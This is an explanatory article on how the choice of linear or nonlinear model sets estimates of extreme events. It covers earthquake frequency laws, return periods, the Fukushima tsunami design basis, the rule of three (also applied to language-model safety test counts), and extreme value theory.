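# Linear and nonlinear models of extreme events: how model choice sets safety margins, from the Fukushima tsunami defences to machine learning

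## What "linear" means in risk assessment, and the basic quantities

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on the Pacific coast of Japan, to a height of about 14 to 15 m. The plant was protected against a tsunami of 5.7 m. *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, a survey by the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), gives both figures. Heights at the plant are measured from a reference mark at the port of Onahama, about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The ground around reactor Units 1 to 4 stood 10 m above that mark, so the water there was 4 to 5 m deep.

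The 5.7 m figure came from a model. Engineers who must protect against events larger than any on record have to extrapolate, which means using a model to estimate values outside the range of the data they fitted it to. Two models can fit the same data equally well and give very different answers outside that range. Part of the argument over which model to trust is about whether it is "linear", a word with at least four meanings in this field.

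A design tsunami height, the water level for which engineers build a plant's tsunami protection, depends on a chain of estimates. Seismologists estimate how often earthquakes occur offshore and how large they can become. A simulation converts an assumed earthquake into a water level at the site, and engineers work out what fails at that level. An error early in the chain affects every later step. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu judge that Fukushima's planners grossly underestimated the magnitude of the earthquake behind the design tsunami. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, also attributes the low tsunami estimate to the assumed magnitude. According to its report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, assessments assumed earthquakes of about magnitude 8 in the Japan Trench, the undersea plate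 boundary off that coast, when they should have assumed magnitude 9. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.

Water level can differ greatly between nearby sites. The same tsunami reached only about 6.5 to 7 m at Fukushima Daini, a sister plant some 10 km from Daiichi, according to TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2011). Damage is also not proportional to water level. At Daiichi, the seawater pumps stood on ground at 4 m and the main buildings at 10 m, so a rise from 5 m to 9 m would have caused much less additional damage than a rise from 9 m to 11 m.

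### Four meanings of "linear"

Seismologists call a relation linear when it makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The standard case is the Gutenberg–Richter relation, the finding that the logarithm of earthquake frequency falls roughly in a straight line as magnitude rises:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

Here *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* reflects how active the region is, and *b* is the slope, usually close to 1. With *b* = 1, a region that has ten earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more per century has one of magnitude 8 or more per century, and one of magnitude 9 or more per thousand years. On an ordinary scale, this is an exponential decline. A straight line on that scale would fall by nine earthquakes per century between magnitudes 7 and 8 and by nine more between 8 and 9, giving a frequency below zero. Straight lines on logarithmic paper also help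 estimate ground shaking. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes maps of ground shaking at three levels of probability, and for other levels it advises readers to plot the three values on log-log paper and interpolate or, "to a limited extent", extrapolate.

In the physics of waves, linearity means that effects add together and scale with their causes. If one patch of rising sea floor makes a wave 1 m high and another makes a wave 2 m high, together they make a wave 3 m high where the crests meet. Doubling the uplift doubles the height of the wave. Linear equations work well in the deep ocean, where a tsunami's height is tiny compared with the depth of the water, but they become less accurate as the wave nears the shore.

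In structural engineering, "linear" means that stress and bending are proportional to load. The structure also springs back when the load is removed. Steel and concrete behave this way up to a point, after which they yield or crack. To estimate what an earthquake does to a building, engineers often model the building as a weight on a springy rod and calculate how hard the ground motion shakes the weight. Real buildings are more complicated, but the USGS notes that some researchers found the nonlinear response of a certain structure to be the linear response times a simple factor. A linear calculation can therefore stay useful somewhat beyond the range where it is strictly true, if someone has worked out the factor.

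In the last sense, "linear" describes a rule under which a regulator assumes that risk changes in proportion to one measured quantity. The best-known example is the linear no-threshold hypothesis in radiation protection, which holds that the risk of cancer and other chance effects is proportional to dose, so that any dose above zero carries some risk. According to the IAEA's safety glossary, the hypothesis is unproven at low doses, and probably unprovable, but is the most defensible basis for safety standards. If it is true, there is a reason to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even below the legal limit. If doses under some threshold do no harm, reducing them further has no benefit. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) describes a proposal by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to drop the ALARA duty. The dose limits would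 stay, with stricter measures as a worker's dose approaches them, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

Proportional rules are also used in testing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability measured in tests. At one failure per 100,000 queries, the expected number for ten million queries is 100. This estimate is reliable only if real queries fail at the same rate as test queries.

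A nonlinear model is not necessarily safer than a linear one. Some of the alternatives to the linear no-threshold model in the IAEA glossary give small doses a higher risk than the line does. Others give them a lower risk, no risk, or a negative risk, meaning that small doses protect health. All of these alternatives are nonlinear, and a regulator who replaced the line with one of them could end up with a stricter or a laxer rule. In earthquake forecasting, a straight Gutenberg–Richter line with *b* = 1 makes magnitude 9 a tenth as frequent as magnitude 8. Cutting the line off just above magnitude 8 makes the model nonlinear and implies that magnitude 9 earthquakes never happen. For a plant on the Japan Trench, the straight line would have been safer. For flood damage, the linear model is less safe, because scaling up the harm from a small flood in proportion misses the jump in damage when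 water reaches the main buildings.

### Hazard curves and return periods

A hazard curve gives, for each size of event, how often per year analysts expect something larger. The USGS explains how to build one for ground shaking. Analysts list every combination of magnitude and location they consider possible near the site, each with a yearly probability, and calculate the shaking each would cause there. Then they add up the probabilities, starting from the strongest shaking. The running total at any level is the yearly chance of exceeding it.

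The method works for water levels too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three earthquakes threaten a coast. On average, one raises the water to 12 m once in 10,000 years, another to 7 m once in 1,000 years, and the third to 3 m once in 100 years. The yearly rate of exceeding 10 m is then 0.0001, of exceeding 5 m 0.0011, and of exceeding 2 m 0.0111. If the analysts leave out the largest earthquake, the curve stops at 7 m, and readers can't tell from its shape that an earthquake is missing.

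The return period is one divided by the yearly rate, so the 10 m level in this example has a return period of 10,000 years. People often misread the term as a timetable. If exceedances are independent and the rate *λ* stays constant, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the return period. For a 10,000-year event and a plant that runs for 50 years, *t/T* is 0.005 and *P* comes to 0.499%, or about 0.5%. When *t* is small compared with *T*, simple division gives nearly the same answer. When it is not, division fails: a 100-year event does not have a 100% chance of happening in a century. The Hong Kong Observatory's *From Coin Flips to Earthquake Prediction* puts the chance that it stays away for the whole hundred years at about 37%.

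| Return period (years) | Chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 475 | 10% | 19% |
| 2,475 | 2% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1% |

The figures for the 100-year event match those in Cal OES's *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, an official California table. The return periods of 475 and 2,475 years come from building codes and hazard maps, which usually start with a round probability over 50 years and derive the return period from it.

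A plant defended against its local 10,000-year flood has a 0.5% chance of facing a larger one within 50 years. For a hundred such plants on unrelated coasts, the chance that at least one does is 39%, the same as the chance of a 100-year event at a single site over that period. These calculations assume independence, which is a simplification, as the Hong Kong Observatory acknowledges for earthquakes.

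### Design basis, safety factor, and two kinds of assessment

The IAEA glossary defines a facility's design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers take explicitly into account, "according to established criteria", so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. The design basis is set by rule and can differ from what the operator has actually built for. At Fukushima Daiichi, the licensed design basis for tsunamis was still the 1960s figure of 3.122 m in March 2011, although TEPCO had since taken measures for 5.7 m.

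Such a number can come from either a deterministic or a probabilistic assessment. A deterministic assessment uses a single value for each key quantity and produces a single result, such as the water level caused by an assumed earthquake at a given place. A probabilistic assessment assigns frequencies to many possible events and uses them to calculate a hazard curve, or also the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor fuel. The 5.7 m was a deterministic result, the highest water level from a set of simulated earthquakes, with no return period attached.

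It still had one, because every height has some rate of exceedance, whether or not anybody calculates it. IAEA recounts that in the 1990s researchers compared earthquake design bases that engineers had set deterministically with probabilistic hazard results. The recurrence times of the design earthquakes ran from 1,000 to 100,000 years, with a median of 10,000. Plants that had followed similar methods thus differed by up to a factor of 100 in how often they should expect an earthquake worse than the one they were designed for. A probabilistic assessment reveals such differences, but its result depends on which events analysts include and on the rates they assign to the rarest ones, for which they have the least data.

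Engineers also add a margin by multiplying the expected load by a fixed number, called a safety factor, to get the required capacity. With a factor of 1.5, a beam expected to carry 100 tonnes must be able to carry 150. For earthquakes beyond the design level, the IAEA cites a factor of 1.4 in European utilities' requirements and 1.67 in the United States. These factors are for shaking, and nobody prescribed them for tsunamis. Applied to the tsunami design height of 5.7 m, they would give 8.0 m and 9.5 m, while the water in 2011 reached roughly two and a half times the design height.

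### The rule of three

Often the only evidence about a rare failure is that it has not happened yet. A simple calculation shows how much that evidence is worth. Suppose each of *n* independent trials fails with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

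Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, traces the rule to papers by Louis (1981) and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), and calls it very accurate for large *n*. At *n* = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. Some statisticians prefer a stricter convention. A University of York note, for example, replaces the 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the bound to about 3.7/*n*.

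Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

The same calculation applies to AI. AdvBench, a public test for language models, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3/520, or about 0.58%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the same confidence level; the rule of three gives 300. Kaur adds that the trials must be roughly independent and the test prompts must resemble what users will really ask. Rewording a single request 520 times therefore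 gives much less evidence than 520 independent prompts. If the prompts don't resemble real requests, the bound is correct only for the test.

Years can also count as trials. If no flood exceeds a given level in 300 years, the upper bound on the yearly rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the return period could be as short as 100 years. The design basis at Fukushima Daiichi relied on records that, according to the IAEA, went back a few hundred years. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 from observation alone would take 30,000 years without such a flood.

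## Estimating the frequency of events larger than any on record

Nobody can observe a coast for 30,000 years, so seismologists estimate the rate of the greatest earthquakes from smaller ones, which happen often enough to count. The Gutenberg–Richter relation, $\log_{10} N = a - bM$, has only two unknowns, $a$ and $b$, and a few decades of moderate earthquakes are enough to determine both. The relation then gives a rate for magnitude 9 earthquakes, even on a coast where none has been recorded. But moderate earthquakes provide very little information about whether the relation stays linear up to magnitude 9.

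### Where the straight line ends

The Gutenberg–Richter relation cannot hold for arbitrarily large earthquakes, because the movement of the plates supplies a finite amount of energy each year. With *b* = 1, magnitude 8 earthquakes are a tenth as common as magnitude 7 earthquakes, but each releases about 32 times as much energy, so as a class they release about three times as much. Magnitude 9 earthquakes release about three times as much again. If this pattern continued at every higher magnitude, earthquakes would release an infinite amount of energy each year.

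The simplest rival to the unlimited line stops dead at a maximum magnitude. Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues (2014), in *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan*, work with this truncated form, which amounts to

$$N(M) = N(M_0)\,\frac{10^{-bM}-10^{-bM_{max}}}{10^{-bM_0}-10^{-bM_{max}}}$$

where $M_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the count and $M_{max}$ the largest possible one. Take *b* = 1 and a maximum of 8.5. Out of 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, the unlimited line puts 100 at magnitude 8 or more and 32 at 8.5 or more. The truncated form puts 71 at 8 or more and none above 8.5.

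A sharp stop is physically odd, so other seismologists let the curve bend down gradually. Kagan and Jackson (2012), in *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence*, multiply the straight line by an exponential taper:

$$N(M) = N(M_t)\,10^{-b(M-M_t)}\,\exp\!\left[10^{1.5(M_t-M_c)}-10^{1.5(M-M_c)}\right]$$

Here $M_t$ is the magnitude above which the catalogue is complete, and $M_c$ is the "corner magnitude", where the curve begins to bend. The curve lies below the straight line by 16% half a magnitude unit below the corner, by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) at the corner, and by a factor of about 280 half a unit above it.

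The characteristic-earthquake model, by contrast, predicts more frequent great earthquakes than a line through the small ones would suggest. In this model, a given stretch of fault repeatedly produces much the same great earthquake, with few earthquakes of intermediate size in between. Ishibe and Shimazaki (2009), in *Seismicity in source regions of large interplate earthquakes around Japan*, compared this model with the Gutenberg–Richter relation in nine source regions. Off Tokachi, on the coast of Hokkaido, instruments recorded a whole cycle, from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in 1952 to a magnitude 8.0 in 2003, and no earthquake in between exceeded magnitude 7.1. All nine regions had fewer than half as many smaller earthquakes as the Gutenberg–Richter relation predicts from the rate of great ones.

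They also ran the calculation in reverse, extending a straight line upward from the small earthquakes. Off Miyagi, this gave about 600 years between great earthquakes of around magnitude 7.5, while the official estimate was 37. Off Tokachi, it gave about 650 years, while the official estimate was 72, although using a newer and shorter catalogue reduced the 650 to 134. Statistical error is large with so few events, and Kagan had argued in the 1990s that such discrepancies are compatible with a straight line. Still, for the magnitude 7.5 to 8 earthquakes of a single fault segment, the straight line looks like the more dangerous model because it gives longer intervals between them.

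At magnitude 9, the characteristic earthquake model becomes the more dangerous choice because it assumes that a segment cannot produce anything larger than its characteristic earthquake. A planner who adopts the model gets a higher rate for magnitude 8 but a rate of zero for anything much bigger.

### Why the expected maximum was too low

Before 2011 many seismologists thought that the Japan Trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake at all. One reason was a regression that Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori published in 1980. At a subduction zone one plate slides beneath another, and Ruff and Kanamori noticed that the largest known earthquakes came from zones where the sinking plate was young and moved fast. There was a mechanical explanation. Young sea floor is warm and buoyant, so it should press hard against the plate above and lock. Old sea floor is cold and dense and might slip down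 quietly. Their later review, *Seismic coupling and uncoupling at subduction zones*, calls the correlation strong. As an equation, it reads

$$M_w = 7.96 - 0.00889\,T + 0.134\,V$$

where $M_w$ is the magnitude of the zone's largest earthquake, *T* the age of the sinking plate in millions of years and *V* the speed of convergence in centimetres per year. The observed magnitudes scattered around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.4.

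On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of about magnitude 9.3 broke the plate boundary off northern Sumatra, where the plate is fairly old and the convergence slow. Stein and Okal, in *Ultralong Period Seismic Study of the December 2004 Indian Ocean Earthquake*, then repeated the regression with updated magnitudes, ages and speeds. The correlation coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.4, which means that age and speed now accounted for about 16% of the variation between zones instead of 64%. Their ages and speeds, put into the 1980 equation, give these results:

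| Subduction zone | Plate age (million years) | Speed (cm per year) | Magnitude from the 1980 equation | Largest known earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sumatra | 72 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 (2004) |
| Northeast Japan | 130 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 (1968), then 9.0 (2011) |
| Cascadia, North America | 9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 (1700) |
| Southern Chile | 26 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 9.6 (1960) |

Ruff and Kanamori's equation underestimated the Sumatra earthquake by nearly four standard deviations. It was of some use in Cascadia, where it pointed to great earthquakes on a coast that had had none in modern times, and geologists later found traces of one. The equation is a linear model in the plain sense of a straight-line regression, and here the linear model was the dangerous one because it was fitted to the largest earthquake on record in each zone. Most records are shorter than the interval between the greatest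 earthquakes. Stein and Okal suspected that much of the apparent difference between zones came from short histories. At the Nankai Trough, south of the Japan Trench, the whole boundary has sometimes slipped in one great earthquake and at other times in several smaller ones, so a short record could show either pattern.

After the Sumatra earthquake, Caltech published a warning from the geologist Kerry Sieh that nobody should assume a quiet subduction zone is incapable of great earthquakes. Sieh wanted GPS networks, costing about $1 million for most zones, to measure whether the plates were locked. He did not want every zone to be rated high risk.

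Japan's official hazard maps had a similar limit, based on the historical record. In 2005 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion divided the Japan Trench into eight source zones and gave each a characteristic earthquake. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, 2011), an article for the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR, lists maximum magnitudes of 8 to 8.3 in the northern zones and below 7.5 in the two southern ones. The Headquarters estimated a return period of 400 years off Fukushima, where few large earthquakes had been recorded. Off Miyagi, just to the north, it put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 or larger within 30 years at 98%.

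An earthquake did begin off Miyagi, but it spread through several neighbouring segments and ruptured an area 450 to 600 km long. The maps allowed for a joint rupture only in two zones off Miyagi, because the committee had evidence of a past one only there. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar are fairly sympathetic to the committee. Its model needed the average interval between ruptures and the date of the last one, and the committee had neither for an earthquake that had never happened in recorded history.

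Plate motion provided other evidence. The Pacific Plate moves under Japan at about 8 cm a year, and the earthquakes of the past 400 years had released only a small part of the strain this should have built up, with estimates ranging from below 10% to 25%. Either the plates were creeping past each other without earthquakes, or strain was building up for a very large one. GPS measurements from the 1990s onward supported the second explanation. Various teams estimated that between 25% and 100% of the motion was going into strain, and the Miyagi segment was strongly locked. The mapmakers left these estimates out because they thought the disagreement between them was too wide. Plate motion can still be used to calculate roughly how long the strain for such an earthquake takes to build up. The 2011 earthquake moved the fault by 25 to 30 m near its centre, and at 8 cm a year a fully locked fault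 stores that much movement in 310 to 375 years, or twice as long if half the motion is creep.

A statistical fit to the recent record would not have helped them. Kagan and Jackson fitted their tapered curve to the region's earthquakes from 1977 to 2010, the largest of which was magnitude 7.7, and got a best-fitting corner magnitude of 7.8. With that corner, the formula makes a magnitude 9 earthquake about $10^{27}$ times rarer than the straight line does, or effectively impossible. Adding the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 raised the fitted corner to 10.97. They also estimated the corner by matching the strain that plate motion supplies with the strain that earthquakes release. That method gave 9.3 both before and after the earthquake, and with that corner, magnitude 9 is only about 30% rarer than on the straight line.

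Worldwide data showed the same reversal. In *Convergence of the frequency-size distribution of global earthquakes*, Bell, Naylor and Main (2013) used all earthquakes above magnitude 5.75 since 1977 to track, month by month, which model ranked higher on a standard statistical criterion. By late 2004 the odds favoured a taper by about 3,000 to 1, with the corner at magnitude 8.0. After the Sumatra earthquake, the evidence favoured the unlimited line instead, and the fitted corner rose to 8.6. After Tohoku, the odds for the unlimited line rose to about 54 to 1 and the corner to 9.0.

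The unlimited line may still be wrong. Bell and colleagues simulated 10,000 catalogues from an unlimited line, and only one gave evidence for the taper as strong as the real catalogue had given before the Sumatra earthquake. They think each region has its own upper limit and many regions have yet to reach theirs. Until a region does, its record looks just like a straight line. Zöller and colleagues similarly point out that the upper confidence limit on the maximum magnitude is usually infinite when estimated from a catalogue alone, because raising $M_{max}$ from, say, 10 to 12 hardly changes what a few centuries of records should contain. For Japan they settle on a maximum of 10, based on tectonic arguments rather than the catalogue.

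### Three answers from one record

Earthquake counts for the Japan Trench show how much the choice of model matters. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar report 78 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more from 1600 until March 2011, about 410 years. Of these, 21 reached magnitude 7.5 and 4 reached magnitude 8.

An analyst who trusts the worldwide slope can fix *b* at 1 and use only the first count. That gives 78/410, or 0.19, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more per year. The rate for magnitude 9 or more is a hundredth of that, which is a return period of about 530 years.

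Another analyst might estimate the slope from the data. The logarithms of the three counts are 1.892, 1.322 and 0.602, and the least-squares line through them has *b* = 1.29. At magnitude 9, the line gives 0.22 earthquakes per 410 years, or about one every 1,900 years.

But the three points curve slightly. The logarithm falls by 0.570 over the first half unit of magnitude and by 0.720 over the second, so the curve seems to steepen by 0.150 with every half unit. A quadratic through all three points continues this pattern, with further falls of 0.870 and 1.021. At magnitude 9 it gives a logarithm of −1.289, or 0.051 earthquakes per 410 years, which is a return period of about 8,000 years.

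| Model | Magnitude 8.5, counts since 1600 | Magnitude 9, counts since 1600 | Magnitude 9, counts since 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, *b* = 1, fixed at magnitude 7 | 170 years | 530 years | 260 years |
| Least-squares line | 430 years | 1,900 years | 4,300 years |
| Quadratic through all three points | 760 years | 8,000 years | 60,000 years |

The figures since 1600 give a 9%, 2.6% or 0.6% chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake during a plant's 50 years of operation, depending on the model. The models' estimates differ by less than a factor of five at magnitude 8.5 and by a factor of 15 at magnitude 9.

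All of the curvature comes from the count of four. A region that averages four great earthquakes in 410 years can easily have two or seven by chance, and an observed count of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere between 1.1 and 10.2. With *b* = 1 measured from magnitude 8 upward, that range puts the return period of magnitude 9 between 400 and 3,800 years. The line fixed at magnitude 7 implies an average of 7.8 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more over the same 410 years. Four or fewer would then occur 11% of the time, so the record gives no good reason to reject that line.

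The quadratic's estimates are very sensitive to small changes in the data. Removing one great earthquake raises its estimated return period for magnitude 9 to 45,000 years, and adding one lowers it to 2,100. With the same changes, the least-squares line gives 3,200 and 1,250 years. Deciding which earthquakes to include can change the count by one. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar exclude the magnitude 8.2 Sanriku earthquake of 1933 when they discuss the past century, because it broke the interior of the Pacific Plate rather than the boundary. If their table also leaves it out, restoring it adds one to each count and cuts the quadratic's estimate from 8,000 to 2,900 years.

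The older counts also appear to be incomplete. The record of significant earthquakes is supposedly complete since 1600, but 43 of the 78 earthquakes have occurred since 1900, at more than three times the earlier yearly rate. At magnitude 7.5 the rate doubles after 1900, and at magnitude 8 it hardly changes, as we would expect if chroniclers missed many of the smaller earthquakes offshore. The modern count is plausible, since Zöller and colleagues count 92 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more for the whole of Japan since 1901 in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's catalogue, and the 43 come from one of the country's several plate boundaries. This comparison cannot test the counts before 1900. Using only the better-recorded years does not help either, because they include just one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, and the three models' estimates then range from 260 to 60,000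 years (last column of the table).

Fixing *b* at 1 is also a judgement. Ishibe and Shimazaki measured 0.87 for the region, and with that slope the 78 earthquakes imply a magnitude 9 every 290 years. Kagan and Jackson used smaller, better-recorded events, 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more between 1977 and 2010, and estimated 300 to 370 years, depending on *b*. Extrapolating from magnitude 5.8 to 9 makes the result very sensitive to the slope. The same 109 earthquakes imply 340 years if *b* is 0.95 and 490 if it is 1. Kagan and Jackson also cite two other teams' estimates, 260 to 880 years and 500 to 1,000 years.

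The longer estimates rely on the last comparable event, an earthquake in the year 869 that left tsunami deposits. If it was as large as the 2011 earthquake and no others that large came between them, the gap was 1,142 years. If the return period were 350 years, the chance of a gap at least that long would be about 4%. This is evidence against a 350-year return period, but it isn't decisive because a single gap gives only a rough estimate of the average.

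The straight line's estimate is consistent with the known record of Japan's largest earthquakes. For the whole of Japan, Zöller and colleagues extrapolate a chance of about 20% that an earthquake of magnitude 9 or larger strikes in any 30 years. They get nearly the same answer from data that stop in March 1981, so the estimate does not depend on including the Tohoku earthquake. A 20% chance in 30 years corresponds to a return period of about 130 years, or about three such earthquakes since 1600. Written history has only the one in 2011, but tsunami deposits have revealed another in the 17th century, off Hokkaido, which *Non-randomness of Japan megaquakes implied by stress recovery and accumulation* (Nanjo, Hori and Iwata, 2025) puts in the same class. The difference between two earthquakes and an expected three could easily be chance. The line may still be somewhat too high, but that error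 would mean spending more on stronger defences, while the quadratic's error would have left a plant exposed.

### The story of the overfitted curve

A popular account of the Fukushima accident blames this choice of curve. According to this account, the engineers plotted earthquake frequencies back to 1600, saw a kink in the data, and fitted a bent curve when they should have drawn a straight Gutenberg–Richter line. The bent curve made a magnitude 9 earthquake seem practically impossible. Statistics teachers like the example because it shows the terrible consequences of overfitting, the error of matching a model to chance features of a sample.

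Hotaling, who traced the story in a blog post, found it in a machine-learning course from Berkeley. The course cites *Fukushima* (Stacey, 2015), a paper of a few pages from Southern New Hampshire University. Stacey states as fact that the structural engineers "overfit their model to the existing data", and credits the two graphs, one bent and one straight, to Nate Silver's 2012 book on prediction, *The Signal and the Noise*. The paper's reference list also includes course notes on the accident by M. Ragheb, but no design document, licence application or statement by anyone who worked on the plant. Hotaling reports finding little else to support the claim.

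According to Hotaling, Silver drew both curves in his graphs himself, using USGS records from January 1964 to March 2011 for a small area around the 2011 epicentre. The plant's first tsunami design height dates from the 1960s, when nearly all of those earthquakes had not yet happened, so the graphs can't be the engineers' work. Silver's graphs illustrate how a forecaster could go wrong, but retellings have treated them as a record of what the engineers did.

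The figures also differ between accounts. Stacey reads the graphs as giving a magnitude 9 earthquake a yearly chance of 0.0071 on the straight line, or once in 140 years, and 0.0001 on the bent one, or once in 10,000 years. The version of the story that Hotaling came across gave 19,000 years for the bent curve, and Hotaling reads Silver's straight line as once in 900 years. To reproduce the bent curve, Hotaling had to guess its formula and settled on a fourth-degree polynomial.

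The known facts about the design also make the story unlikely. The 5.7 m design height came from a deterministic calculation, which does not involve fitting a curve to frequencies. The error was in the assumed magnitudes, which stayed around 8 because experts took the largest earthquakes in the historical record to be the largest possible, and because many believed that old sea floor does not produce giant earthquakes. Hotaling quotes Emile Okal, Stein's co-author on the Sumatra study, describing that belief.

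Silver's name for the bent curve, "characteristic fit", is also misleading. His curve gives a lower frequency of great earthquakes than the straight line does, whereas the model that Ishibe and Shimazaki tested gives a higher one.

A quadratic has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any three points, and its perfect fit to the Japan Trench counts is no evidence for it. Its curvature depends on just four earthquakes but determines the whole extrapolation. The 530-year estimate, with *b* = 1, is steadier because its slope comes from thousands of earthquakes elsewhere rather than from three local counts. A straight line alone does not make an estimate better, since other straight lines give very different results. The least-squares line gives a magnitude 9 every 1,900 years, and the line Stacey drew through earthquakes from all of Japan gives one every 20 years, which Stacey also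 thinks unlikely.

### Extreme value theory

Flood engineers also need to estimate how often water will rise higher than any level on record, but they have no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter relation for the height of the sea at a harbour. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to estimate the frequency of even larger ones. Researchers have recently used it to forecast rare failures of language models.

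Its central result concerns the amount by which observations exceed a high threshold. For a very wide range of distributions, whatever their shape lower down, these excesses come closer and closer to one family of curves as the threshold rises. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution. If *u* is the threshold, the chance that an observation above *u* exceeds it by more than *y* is approximately

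$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter *ξ* (xi) determines how the tail declines. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential decline. When *ξ* is negative, the tail ends at a maximum of $u - \sigma/\xi$. When *ξ* is positive, there is no maximum and the tail declines slowly, so an event several times larger than any on record is a serious possibility.

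The Gutenberg–Richter relation belongs to this family. Under it, the frequency of earthquakes declines exponentially with magnitude, so *ξ* is zero. When size is measured by energy, which grows 32-fold per unit of magnitude, the same relation with *b* = 1 has *ξ* = 1.5. A tail with *ξ* of 1 or more has no finite average, which is why extending the line without limit would require infinite energy.

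An engineer usually wants the level that goes with a chosen return period *T*. If the water exceeds the threshold *λ* times a year on average, then the level is

$$x_T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

or $u + \sigma \ln(\lambda T)$ when *ξ* is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sea at some harbour rises above 2 m once in ten years and that the scale is 1 m. For a 100-year return period *λT* is 10, and for 10,000 years it is 1,000.

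| Shape parameter *ξ* | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.8 m | 5.0 m | 5.7 m |
| 0 | 4.3 m | 6.6 m | 8.9 m |
| 0.2 | 4.9 m | 9.6 m | 16.9 m |

(One of these levels happens to equal the design height at Fukushima Daiichi.) At 100 years the three tails differ by about a metre, and a century of measurements would not be enough to distinguish them. At 10,000 years the highest is three times the lowest. With *ξ* = −0.2 the sea can never exceed 7 m. The choice of *ξ* has an even larger effect on how often a wall of a given height would be overtopped. For a 6 m wall, this would happen once in about 31,000 years if *ξ* is −0.2, once in 550 years if it is zero, and once in 190 years if it is 0.2.

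On a plot of water level against the logarithm of the return period, *ξ* = 0 gives a straight line, negative values give a curve below it, and positive values give a curve above it. Assuming a straight line therefore overestimates extreme water levels if the true tail has an upper limit, and dangerously underestimates them if the tail is heavy. The data will seldom show which is the case. In the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the standard error of *ξ* is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for *k* exceedances. A hundred years of records at this harbour would contain about ten exceedances. If *ξ* were really zero, the standard error would be 0.32 and the 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.6. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take a hundred exceedances, or about a thousand years of records. The engineer could lower the threshold to include more exceedances, but the theory holds only for high thresholds,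 and everyday high tides may follow quite a different curve from storm surges or tsunamis.

The theory also assumes that the exceedances are independent, so analysts must first group observations that belong to one event, such as several high readings during one storm or an earthquake and its aftershocks. The theory further requires past and future exceedances to come from the same population, which is the assumption most likely to fail on a coast like Fukushima's. If every tsunami in a harbour's record came from a magnitude 8 earthquake on one segment, the fitted tail describes only such tsunamis. Even if it fits the record well, it contains no information about an earthquake that breaks five segments at once. Bell and colleagues similarly treat Sumatra as a draw from a distinct population with a higher limit. A confidence interval doesn't cover this error, because its calculation assumes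 a single population.

The standard form of the theory also assumes that the hazard does not change over time, so *λ*, *σ* and *ξ* are the same next year as they were a century ago. Zöller and colleagues make the same assumption for earthquakes. The official Japanese maps instead used probabilities that rise with the time since a segment last broke, on the assumption that strain has to build up again.

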